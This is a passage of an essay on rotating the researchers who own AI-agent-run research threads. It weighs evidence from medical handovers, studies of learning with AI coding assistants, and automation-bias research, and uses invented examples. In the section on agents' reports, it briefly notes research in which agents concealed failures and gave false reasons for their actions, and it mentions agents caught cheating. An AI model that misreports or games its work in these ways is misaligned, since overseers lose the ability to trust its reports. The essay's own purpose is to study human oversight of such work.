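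To measure honest reporting, each owner would estimate how likely the thread's main results were to hold up on new data, and a separate team would rerun them. The organisers could tell a random half of all owners, a month in advance, that a successor might take over. If the owners who were told this but then stayed also became more candid, the expectation of a successor would be the cause, as it was at the Argentine bank.

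The trial would need a lot of threads. Suppose each thread contains one planted fault, and owners who stay find 30% of the faults while new owners find 50%. The organisers would need about 93 threads in each group, or 372 across the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Planting several faults in each thread would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because someone who misses one fault in a thread is more likely to miss the others.

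## What is lost when a thread changes hands?

A new owner may see faults that the old one missed, but she starts without much of what he knew. The agents' logs hold some of that knowledge, and the old owner can explain more of it. The rest is lost when he moves on, possibly without anyone noticing, because a forgotten problem leaves no visible sign in the thread.

### What the new owner needs to know

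The easiest thing to pass on is the thread's current state, which includes the best method so far, its score, and the experiments still running. The new owner also needs the reasons for past choices. If she doesn't know that her predecessor dropped a dataset because many of its answers were wrong, she may bring it back. She needs to know which attempts failed, so that she doesn't repeat them unknowingly, and how thorough they were, since an idea that failed once on a broken test may deserve another try.

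Doubts about results are harder to hand over. An owner often distrusts a score before she can say exactly why, and there is no obvious place to record a hunch. Unfinished commitments are also easy to lose, such as a promise to send data to another team or an agreement to keep a number out of a talk until someone has repeated the experiment.

In an invented example of how this can go wrong, Nadia's agents are training a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. They have tried three methods and scored each on 500 questions. The model responds correctly to 305 (61%) without the extra training and 370 (74%) with method C.

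Nadia notices that about 60 of the test questions look like reworded questions from the training data, which would make them too easy. She asks an agent to check for overlap. The agent searches for identical wording, finds none, and logs the check as passed. Nadia isn't convinced, but her turn is nearly over. She asks the evaluation team, which wants to use method C, to wait until someone has looked again. An agent then writes a summary for Owen, the next owner:

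> Method C is the best so far, at 74%, compared with 61% without training. Methods A and B gave no gain. The overlap check passed. The next step is to repeat this with a larger model.

Owen could compare this with the logs line by line and find no mistake. He would still start the larger run without knowing that Nadia distrusts the result or that another team is waiting.

Suppose Nadia is right, and method C got all 60 suspect questions right while the untrained model got 20. On the other 440 questions the scores are 310 and 285, so the gain shrinks from 13 percentage points to less than six. A few more sentences would have told Owen to check:

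> I don't trust the overlap check, because it only looked for identical wording. About 60 test questions look like reworded training questions. Rescore without them before using a larger model. The evaluation team is waiting for the answer.

The agent had no reason to include Nadia's doubt. Scores and passed checks are recorded in files, but her doubt was only a guess she hadn't written down.

### A standard handover in nine hospitals

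The best measurements of handovers come from medicine, because patients often change doctors and hospitals record what happens to them. Starmer (2014) led a test of I-PASS, a standard handover, among residents (qualified doctors still training in a specialty) in nine children's medicine programmes in the United States and Canada.

Each letter in the name stands for something the handover should include. The last column of this table applies the same headings to a research thread.

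| Element | On the ward | On a research thread |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How far to trust the main result |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current plan | The present state, the failed attempts and the reasons for past choices |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Experiments to run and promises to keep |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong and what to do if it does | Which results are in doubt and what would settle them |
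| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points back | The new owner explains the thread to the old one |

Besides handing out a list, the hospitals gave residents a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play. They also taught senior doctors to observe handovers and comment on them, and ran a publicity campaign with its own logo and posters. Each patient's handover was both written and spoken.

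The researchers counted errors for six months before the change and for the same calendar months after it, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as expected if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, hardly longer than before.

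Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, but medication errors, the most common kind, did not change significantly. Perhaps drug orders were already in the hospital's records, while doctors had to pass on the reasoning behind a diagnosis themselves. If so, a structured handover of a research thread would help most by passing on information that isn't in the agents' logs.

The study had no comparison group, so something else might have reduced errors at the same time. The nurses who looked for errors also knew whether the new handover was in use, although the doctors who classified each incident did not. Much of the improvement came from two hospitals that started with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions. Based on the published counts, the combined rate at the other seven fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1. That is still worthwhile for a few minutes' talk, but errors did not fall significantly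 at three of the nine hospitals, even though handovers improved at all of them.

Better notes do not always lead to better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handovers after trainee surgeons adopted the same method. Eighteen months later, the notes were still better on eight of nine measures, but patients returned to hospital about as often as before, and the rates of infections and blood clots did not change significantly. Complications like these have many causes besides a poor handover, so a study of this size could easily have missed a small benefit.

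Because Starmer's team introduced everything together, nobody can tell which part mattered most. For a research thread, the easiest part to copy is having the new owner repeat the main points back. In that step, Owen would have told Nadia that the overlap check had passed, and she could have said that she didn't believe it.

### Does a handover do harm?

Even a good handover may be worse than none. Anaesthetists have studied this closely because one sometimes takes over from another during an operation.

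*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 13 observational studies and one randomised trial. The largest observational study covered 313,066 patients in Ontario, Canada. In 5,941 of the operations, the first anaesthetist handed over to another and did not return. Within 30 days, 44% of those patients had died, gone back into hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of the others.

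Much of that gap arose because the operations were different. Those with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the rest, and 42% were urgent, compared with 28%. The Ontario researchers adjusted for this by giving extra weight to unusual cases, such as short planned operations that had a handover, until the two groups looked alike. That reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 6.8, which still means one more patient with a bad outcome for every 15 handovers.

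The randomised trial, HandiCAP, did not confirm this harm. Twelve German hospitals randomly assigned 1,817 patients to have a handover or keep the same anaesthetist. The trial counted much the same kinds of bad outcomes as were counted in Ontario, and 30% of patients with a handover had one, compared with 33% of those without. The difference could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more, so handovers in hospitals like these are unlikely to do as much harm as the Ontario figures suggest.

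One explanation is that the Ontario study did not fully adjust for trouble during the operation. An operation that goes badly takes longer and is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift, so trouble can cause a handover as well as result from one. The billing records did not show when each handover took place, so there was no way to tell whether the trouble or the handover came first. The trial assigned handovers at random, so trouble during the operation could not determine which patients had one.

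But the two studies also looked at different kinds of handover. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' notes from a talk by Melanie Meersch-Dini, one of HandiCAP's investigators, the trial left out operations at night and at weekends, when staff are more tired. The researchers told anaesthetists what information to pass on, but not how. Each German operating room also had a supervising anaesthetist, who covered three or four rooms at once and could presumably fill some gaps. In Ontario, one anaesthetist usually looked after one patient directly.

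Both results could therefore be right. A planned daytime handover, with a supervisor who knows the case, may do little harm, while an unplanned one at midnight may do a lot. A scheduled change of thread owner is closer to the handovers in the German trial, and a sudden resignation is closer to those in Ontario.

Zou and colleagues combined eight studies and found a 44% higher risk of death or complications after a handover, but this estimate is not conclusive. For six of the eight studies, their results table gives adjusted odds that were at most 12% higher, and in three of those six the odds were lower. An average of such figures could hardly reach 44%, so the combined estimate may include unadjusted figures. Zou and colleagues also warn that the studies do not establish that handovers cause the harm.

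### When doctors move to another ward

An operation lasts hours and a thread can last months, so changes of ward staff are a closer comparison. Residents typically move to another ward every few weeks and leave their patients with someone new.

*Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients* (Denson, Jensen and colleagues, 2016) covers 230,701 stays at ten American hospitals for military veterans. It examines changes of the intern (a first-year trainee doctor), a more senior resident, or both. Senior doctors could stay, so even changing both did not replace the whole team.

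In the main analysis, patients were more likely to die in hospital if their intern changed, whether or not the resident also changed. When only the resident changed, deaths in hospital did not differ significantly, but deaths within 30 and 90 days were higher after every kind of change. But when Denson and colleagues compared patients admitted in the two days before a change with patients admitted on the same days of the week two weeks later, they found no significant differences in deaths.

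The main analysis probably exaggerated the harm, because sicker patients stay longer and are more likely to be on the ward when the doctors change. If doctors change every 28 days, a patient who stays two days has about a 7% chance of being there for a change, while one who stays 14 days has a 50% chance. Difficult research threads also last longer and go through more owners, so a laboratory that simply compared threads with many owners to threads with few would probably blame handovers for problems caused by the threads' difficulty.

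*Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* (Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of this bias. It grouped 95,282 patients at four Toronto hospitals by whether residents changed on the first Monday after admission, so a longer stay did not make a patient more likely to be in the changeover group. Patients in that group stayed 0.2 days longer and were no more likely to die within a week.

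On the day of the change, hospitals sent home 10.9 patients per 100, compared with 11.6 on other Mondays. The new residents may have hesitated to discharge patients they had just met. New thread owners may similarly put off accepting a result or ending a line of work. A delay of a few days would do little harm unless it held up other threads.

Until mid-2013, these hospitals changed residents and the senior doctors in charge on the same day. They then created some overlap by changing the senior doctors two or three days after the residents, so that one person who knew the patients was always there. A change of residents lengthened stays by about 5% before the reform and about 2% after it, but the improvement could be due to chance.

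Fully trained doctors also seem to hand over safely in most cases. In *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality*, Farid, Tsugawa and Jena (2021) studied American doctors who work a block of days on the ward and then leave their patients to a colleague. They compared patients who arrived one or two days before a doctor's final day with similar patients who arrived six or seven days before it. The later arrivals were much more likely to change doctors, but 10.6% of each group died within 30 days of leaving hospital.

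Among the sickest quarter of patients, deaths were about one percentage point higher for the late arrivals. *Impact of Resident Rotations on Critically Ill Patient Outcomes*, a French study of intensive care, found a different pattern. The arrival of new residents every six months had no significant effect on deaths overall, but deaths were higher among the less severely ill. It is plausible that handovers do the most harm to complicated cases, and perhaps to complicated threads, but with such different results, neither study is much evidence about which threads would be hardest to hand over.

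The better-designed hospital studies suggest that routine staff changes do little measurable harm on average. That is only partly reassuring for research. A patient whose doctor has missed something will often get visibly worse, and a nurse will call for help. There would be no such warning in Owen's thread, because its score would stay at 74% until someone tested method C on better questions.

### Picking up the work again

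Even when a handover loses nothing, the new owner needs time to understand what she has received. Programmers need this time even when they return to their own code. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmer started working on the code again within a minute of an interruption in only 10% of sessions, and made an edit without first looking at other parts of the code in only 7%.

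These people were returning to work they already knew. A new thread owner has no memory of the work, so she should need much longer, though the study did not test that.

The departing owner may keep thinking about the unfinished thread. *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (Leroy, 2009) found in two experiments that people struggle to stop thinking about an unfinished task and do worse on the next one, which Leroy calls attention residue. According to the British Psychological Society, people in one of the experiments moved from a word puzzle to judging job applicants' CVs. Those who had finished the puzzle under time pressure judged the CVs better than both those who had not finished it and those who had finished it without pressure. Leroy thinks a deadline helps people feel a task is really over.

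The experiments used short tasks, so they do not show how long a researcher would keep thinking about a thread after half a year on it. They do support setting a definite end to each turn, and they give another reason to change owners between series of experiments. An owner who leaves mid-series may spend her first weeks on the next thread wondering how the series turned out. That might make her easier for her successor to consult, but less useful on her new thread.

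Handing over a thread costs time once per turn, while switching between threads costs time every day. A rough formula separates them:

hours lost per month = *H* ÷ *T* + *s* × *n*

*H* is the number of hours both owners spend on a handover, *T* is the length of a turn in months, *s* is the time it takes to pick up a thread after working on another, and *n* is the number of switches in a month. Suppose a handover takes 60 hours, a turn lasts six months, and an owner of several threads switches three times a day, taking 20 minutes each time. Handovers on one thread then take an average of 10 hours a month, and her switching takes 20 hours in a month of 20 working days.

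The numbers are invented, but they show why an organisation should measure both losses of time. Never changing the owner would save the 10 hours but not the 20. If the organisation gave her one thread at a time, it could halve the length of her turns and she would still lose less time than before. An overlap temporarily increases both losses, because the two owners spend more hours on the handover and each has an extra thread to switch to.

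Switching mostly wastes time, and the owner can usually recover what she has forgotten from her own notes. But after a handover, the new owner may not know that there is anything to look for.

### Progress files and failed attempts

Software can record work that people forget to write down. In *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, DeLine and Parnin (2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to resume interrupted work. They then tested two automatic records in a laboratory: a summary of what the programmer had been doing and a chronological list of it. Programmers with either record completed their tasks at twice the rate of those who had only notes.

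These programmers were again returning to their own tasks, so the record only had to jog their memories. A list of recent actions would mean less to someone new. The result is still encouraging for AI-run threads, because agents produce this kind of record automatically.

Agents also need good handovers between their own sessions. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had Claude spend a few days writing a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. He is not a cosmologist and could not have written the program himself in a reasonable time.

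Claude kept a progress file for its later sessions. He recommends that such a file contain the current status, completed tasks, failed approaches and why they failed, accuracy at important stages, and known limitations. If the file omits the failed approaches, later sessions will try them again. In his example of a good entry, the agent names an equation-solving method that didn't work, briefly gives the reason, and names the method it used instead.

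This covers more than most people would write down, but it leaves out promises to colleagues, which the agent may never have heard about. It also has a place for known limitations but none for suspicions, so Nadia's doubt would be missing unless she had told the agent about it.

A person can learn a lot from such records. Mishra-Sharma followed the code's change history, looked up whatever he didn't recognise, and picked up much of the physics. He compares the history to lab notes from "a fast, hyper-literal postdoc." But he had chosen the goal, and he read the history as the work progressed. A successor would have to read months of it at once, after the interesting decisions had been made.

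He could also check the result reliably by comparing it with a program cosmologists already trusted. But for a while Claude tested its code with only one set of physical assumptions, which made errors much harder to catch. A successor who read only that the tests had passed would not have known how little they covered. Most research threads have no trusted answer to compare with, so a gap in testing like this could last much longer.

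### An agent's account of its own work

Software can log an agent's commands and outputs as they occur, but the agent chooses what to include in a report explaining them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures in their reports and gave reasons that had not driven their actions. An honest agent can also leave out a failure because it seems unimportant, as human researchers do.

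Readers often trust these reports too much. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Owen would make the same mistake if he accepted the overlap check because it was logged as passed.

A new owner could avoid this loss by reading everything, but would rarely have time. The weak-to-strong agents finished their research in five days, working a combined 800 hours. If each hour left five pages worth reading, and the new owner could carefully read 30 pages an hour, reading the record would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks.

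A new owner will therefore depend on summaries and searches. If she asks an agent to summarise the thread, she will get something like the note that misled Owen. She would do better to ask for every check that passed on the first attempt, the code each one ran, and every excluded result. She could then open the original files for the few results that matter most. An agent that searched for how the overlap check worked would quickly have found that it compared only exact wording.

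Sawada and colleagues found that programmers already take over a lot of agent-written work, but their count of later changes does not show how long people needed to understand the files or what they misunderstood. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that developers become "cognitively distant" from code they only review and have trouble fixing even simple faults in it. Someone who takes over from such a developer has to learn the code, and the departing owner may not be able to explain it.

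The owner has to write down a doubt while she still has it, because no search will find one that nobody recorded. The entry can be short, like on-call engineers' handover notes. It should include the result, what looks wrong, and an experiment that would settle the doubt. Each time she accepts a result, an agent could ask her what would make her withdraw it.

An organisation could also measure how many doubts its handovers lose. The outgoing owner would give a colleague a list of the three results she trusts least before talking to her successor. The successor would read the record and make his own list. If Nadia listed method C and Owen did not, the colleague would know that Owen had not picked up her doubt from the record, and Nadia could still tell him about it before she left.

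## Does time on a thread still bring understanding?

A handover can lose only what the outgoing owner knew. Nadia had a doubt to pass on because she had looked at the test questions herself. If she had only watched the score go up, Owen would have received the same misleading summary, but the handover would have lost nothing.

The argument for a lasting owner also depends on time bringing understanding. A researcher in her tenth month on a thread is more useful than she was in her second only if she learned something in between. When she wrote the code and ran the experiments herself, she was almost certain to learn. Now that agents do most of that work, she could spend those months accepting results she can't explain.

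Nobody seems to have measured what owners of AI-run threads learn over months. The closest experiments lasted an hour or two and tested programmers.

### Learning a library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half could ask a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could, then quizzed them on Trio without AI.

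The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary), and it appeared among both newer programmers and those with seven or more years of experience. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

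The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors. This is worrying for thread owners, whose job is largely to work out why a result might be wrong.

Scores also varied a great deal among the people who had the assistant, depending on how they used it:

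| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
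| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last row is the most encouraging for owners, because the people in it let the AI write the code and still learned how it worked. But there were only two of them, and people who ask good questions may already be better programmers. Participants who copied the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so spending longer on the work was not enough by itself to raise scores.

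When an owner's agents report a strange result, she can ask them to explain it, or she can tell them to fix it and rerun the experiment. If the pattern in the table holds for research, she will learn much more by asking for an explanation.

### When an agent edits the code

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied a setup closer to the way owners work now. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add features to it without the agent.

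The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood much less of their code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better programs. After adjusting for the quality of the first program, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent group did worse.

Students who approved the agent's edits one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by sending the next request. The careful reviewers also knew more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Six students asked the agent to explain the whole project. They averaged 64%, although they had as much background knowledge as most other students. Perhaps students learn less from a general explanation of a project than from asking about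 one part that puzzles them.

The agent users could tell they understood less but preferred the agent anyway. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." An owner may likewise know she should read more of her agents' work and still not do it.

Both experiments used models that are far out of date. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using agents that need less help. But neither the students nor the hired programmers had any reason to care about the code a week later, whereas an owner has to answer questions about her thread for months.

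### Slow learning or a low ceiling

People seem to learn less per hour when AI does the work, but that could support either side of the dispute. An owner who learns slowly but steadily needs a longer turn, while one who soon stops learning gains nothing from it.

A simple learning curve shows the difference:

*U* = *C* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

*U* is the share of questions about the thread that the owner could answer without AI after *t* months. *C* is the highest share she would ever reach, and *τ* sets how slowly she approaches it. After *τ* months, she has covered 63% of the distance. The figures below are invented:

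| Owner | *C* | *τ* | After 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work by hand | 90% | 2 months | 57% | 86% | 90% |
| Uses agents and learns slowly | 90% | 6 months | 26% | 57% | 78% |
| Uses agents and soon stops learning | 40% | 2 months | 25% | 38% | 40% |

The two owners who use agents look almost the same after two months, but after a year one knows nearly twice as much as the other. If the organisation replaces the slow learner at six months, it loses the further 21 percentage points she would have gained by the end of the year. If it replaces the owner who has stopped learning, within two months a similar successor will know two-thirds as much as she did.

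An hour-long experiment cannot distinguish between these owners. Shen and Tamkin's results on errors suggest that how much an owner learns depends a lot on what she does when something breaks. The researchers on the weak-to-strong project learned how agents cheat by catching them doing it. If an owner hands every failure back to the agents, she will probably stop learning early. More reliable agents would have the same effect, because fewer failures would reach her.

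### Researchers who no longer read the code

Some people at AI companies say they have already lost track of the work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that AI researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to take "true ownership" of work that models drive. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote more of the passage, where he says researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and admits, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says people there now have to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first produced.

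If an owner sees her thread only through a model's summaries, staying longer mostly brings her more summaries. She could own the thread for a year and never learn about a problem like the one Nadia noticed.

Selsam mentions the will to take ownership as well as the ability. The Anthropic employee who felt lost on days when everything broke said that on good days "nothing I do matters." Someone who feels that way has little reason to study what the agents did, however long she stays on the thread.

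These remarks come from only three people, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal. Selsam was also arguing that AI is becoming dangerous. According to the same statement, designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments still holds research back, so people evidently have to understand something. An owner might know why a result is doubtful without having read the program that produced it.

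Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in 2,135 public code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. In early 2024, before coding agents were common, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026, they were leaving 1.82 on changes with no sign of AI use and 1.44 on changes with signs of it.

Most of this fall comes from changes getting larger. The published counts imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 for changes without detected AI and 770 for changes with it, so reviewers have much more to understand in each one. Over the same period, average comments per change fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, with or without signs of AI.

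The number of comments is also a rough measure of understanding, because a reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to add, and better code needs fewer comments. The count left out reviewers' general remarks and included lines in automatically generated files. Many changes with no sign of AI probably involved it, because some tools leave no trace. Public projects may differ from the private ones inside AI companies.

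Bodkin and colleagues accept that a fall in comments does not prove that people understand less, but they treat it as a reason to look more closely. The figures also describe people who review a colleague's changes, so they don't show how much the person directing the agents knows.

### What experts get from agents

There is better evidence that understanding is still useful. In its study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task from the transcript. Claude based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

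Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices achieved this in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' still ended in verified success, compared with 15% of experts'. Novices also gave up on 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

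The results do not show that people gain expertise by working with agents. Many of the experts presumably learned their subjects before agents existed, and Anthropic did not compare people's first month on a project with their sixth. The ratings may also exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went smoothly could have looked more expert than she was.

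Most of the benefit came from moving from novice to intermediate. This favors rotation, because a successor from the same field would probably start at the intermediate level or above. But Anthropic rated people's knowledge of a task, not their knowledge of a thread's history. Owen could be an expert on language models and still not know that 60 of the test questions were suspect.

Experts are best able to understand the agents' work, but they also have more of it to keep up with. A typical instruction from an expert led Claude to take 12 actions and produce about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

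Even so, the students' results suggest that existing knowledge helps people learn from what agents produce. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the agent users who had done better on a web programming test understood their own code better. Their first programs were no better than the weaker students', because the agent wrote good code for everyone. An organisation therefore can't tell from the quality of a thread's results how well its owner understands it.

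### Two months to catch up

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to require proof that people understand the research they are responsible for. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of those people has to be able to explain it, but no one person has to understand all of it. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what experts generally know.

When someone leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would also give the people who continue to build on that person's work a fixed period to show that they understand it. The organisation would set the period in advance, according to the risk. They suggest two months for important systems.

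They don't give evidence for that figure, and nobody has tried the scheme. The period is about as long as Google's experienced engineers in California spent learning three new services before they began shadowing shifts. It also fits the Brazilian interviewee's estimate that a newcomer needs a month or two to start understanding a software project. But those people worked without today's agents.

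Turns shorter than two months would defeat the purpose of the rule. If a thread had a single owner and was reassigned every six weeks, each owner would leave before the two-month deadline for showing that she understands the thread, and her successor would get a new deadline. The organisation could follow the rule for years without anyone understanding the research.

Shorter turns could work if someone who knows the thread stays on it. A team with a weekly on-call duty could meet the standard because its members remain responsible for the thread between shifts. Two owners who leave at different times could also meet it. A former owner who still works for the company could help, but only while she remembers the thread and has some responsibility for it.

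### Testing owners without their agents

A laboratory could find out whether owners still learn from staying on a thread by randomly assigning new owners to turns of two, four or eight months and testing each of them, without AI, in the last week of their turn. Without random assignment, managers might keep the fastest learners on longer, which would make long turns look better than they are.

The test could follow Balepur and colleagues' design, with questions about the person's own work and then a practical task. The examiners might ask an owner why her predecessor dropped a dataset, what the main overlap check compared, and which result she trusted least. She would then have an hour to plan the next experiment, using the thread's files but no agent. Judges who didn't know how long she had owned the thread would mark her answers.

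For comparison, a colleague from the same field would spend one day reading the thread's record and then take the same test. The owner's lead over that colleague would show how much she knew that a newcomer could not quickly learn from the record, which is the knowledge a change of owner puts at risk.

Someone would have to supervise the test. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. The laboratory should also keep the test date secret and test each owner only once, because owners who expected a test would study for it.

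If the difference between two turn lengths were as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, the laboratory would need about 30 owners in each of three groups, or 90 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size, it would need about 115 in each group.

If owners' lead over the one-day readers was still growing between four months and eight, that would be a good reason to let them stay. If their lead was no larger after eight months than after two, the thread would lose little knowledge when they were replaced. If no group of owners beat the one-day readers, neither keeping owners nor rotating them would be preserving any understanding, and the laboratory would first have to change how its owners work.

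## Who answers for a result after the owner has changed?

An organisation can name a researcher as the owner of a thread whether or not she understands it. Once the thread has had several owners, the organisation must also decide who answers for a mistake.

In this invented example, agents are training a model to repair faulty programs. In January Ines, the first owner, approves a scoring rule that counts a repair as successful unless a test reports a failure. Jonas takes over in April. In May he accepts a new training method that raises the score from 310 of 500 programs (62%) to 390 (78%), and another team starts using the method.

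Kavya takes over in August, opens some of the repaired programs, and finds that they never finish running. A program that never finishes produces no failure, so the rule counts it as a success. There were 20 such programs before the new method and 110 after it. Subtracting them gives true scores of 290 before and 280 after, so the method made the model slightly worse.

Someone now has to explain the mistake, withdraw the result, warn the other team and perhaps take some blame. Who does this depends on how the organisation assigns threads:

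| | One lasting owner | Scheduled change of owner | Team ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the scoring rule | Ines | Ines, who now works on something else | Whoever remembers the discussion |
| Explains why the result passed | Ines | Jonas | The whole team |
| Withdraws the result and warns its users | Ines | Kavya | The whole team, after the person on duty stops the runs |

An owner who keeps the thread throughout can do everything quickly, but she has to expose her own mistake. After two changes of owner, Kavya has the authority to act, while Ines and Jonas can explain what was done. If the three had owned the thread as a team, they would all have approved the rule and the result, so each could reasonably feel a third of the blame or none.

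Under rotation, the fairest starting point is that each owner answers for the decisions they made during their turn, and the current owner also answers for what colleagues rely on today. Ines should have tried the rule on programs that crash or hang, and Jonas should have opened a few repaired programs before accepting a 16-point jump. Kavya made neither mistake, but she answers for the delay if she waits a month to warn the other team.

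It is harder to say how far Jonas should have questioned a rule he inherited. He would bear much of the blame if Ines had told him that she never tested the rule on programs that hang, but most would stay with her if she had told him it was sound.

### Does accountability make people check more?

Assigning blame correctly is fair, but it improves research only if people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for the decision. Psychologists began testing this effect with automated flying aids in the 1990s.

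In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a task in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of the 80 students also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions.

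In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had students and commercial pilots fly similar simulated flights. In both groups, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This suggests that people should feel responsible.

Organisations can't assign a feeling of accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that making pilots accountable as part of an experiment did not significantly change their performance. Performance differed only when the researchers later sorted the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. This finding weakens one argument for the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, in which researchers explain their work to independent auditors. Bodkin and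 colleagues cite related work by Mosier's group as experimental evidence that such audits would make researchers check more.

In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did make fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless they were held accountable.

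What an owner has to answer for therefore seems to affect whether she opens the repaired programs. She has a reason to open them if she answers for whether her results hold up, but a reason not to if she answers mainly for how many experiments her agents finish.

Telling people that they are responsible may not change how they act. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Reminding them that the decision was theirs did not make them check the system's advice more, but warning them that the system could make errors did. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants.

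Skitka found much the same in a second flight experiment. Neither an order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced errors significantly. But students who were told how people come to rely too much on such aids followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

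That experiment is also relevant to team ownership, because it compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The researchers told both members of each pair that they were responsible for watching the system, yet the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. The second member also had a page of multiplication problems to do, which may explain part of the result, but a colleague who shares a thread usually has other work too.

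Timing probably matters as well. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review of accountability between people, which found the greatest benefits when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves but did not know to whom. One likely reason is that people can tailor their answer to please a listener whose opinion they know. An owner should therefore learn at the start of her turn that somebody, not necessarily her own manager, will question her decisions.

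These short experiments are reasonable evidence that accountability can make people more careful for an afternoon. A thread owner would have to stay careful for months, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects last.

### The moral crumple zone

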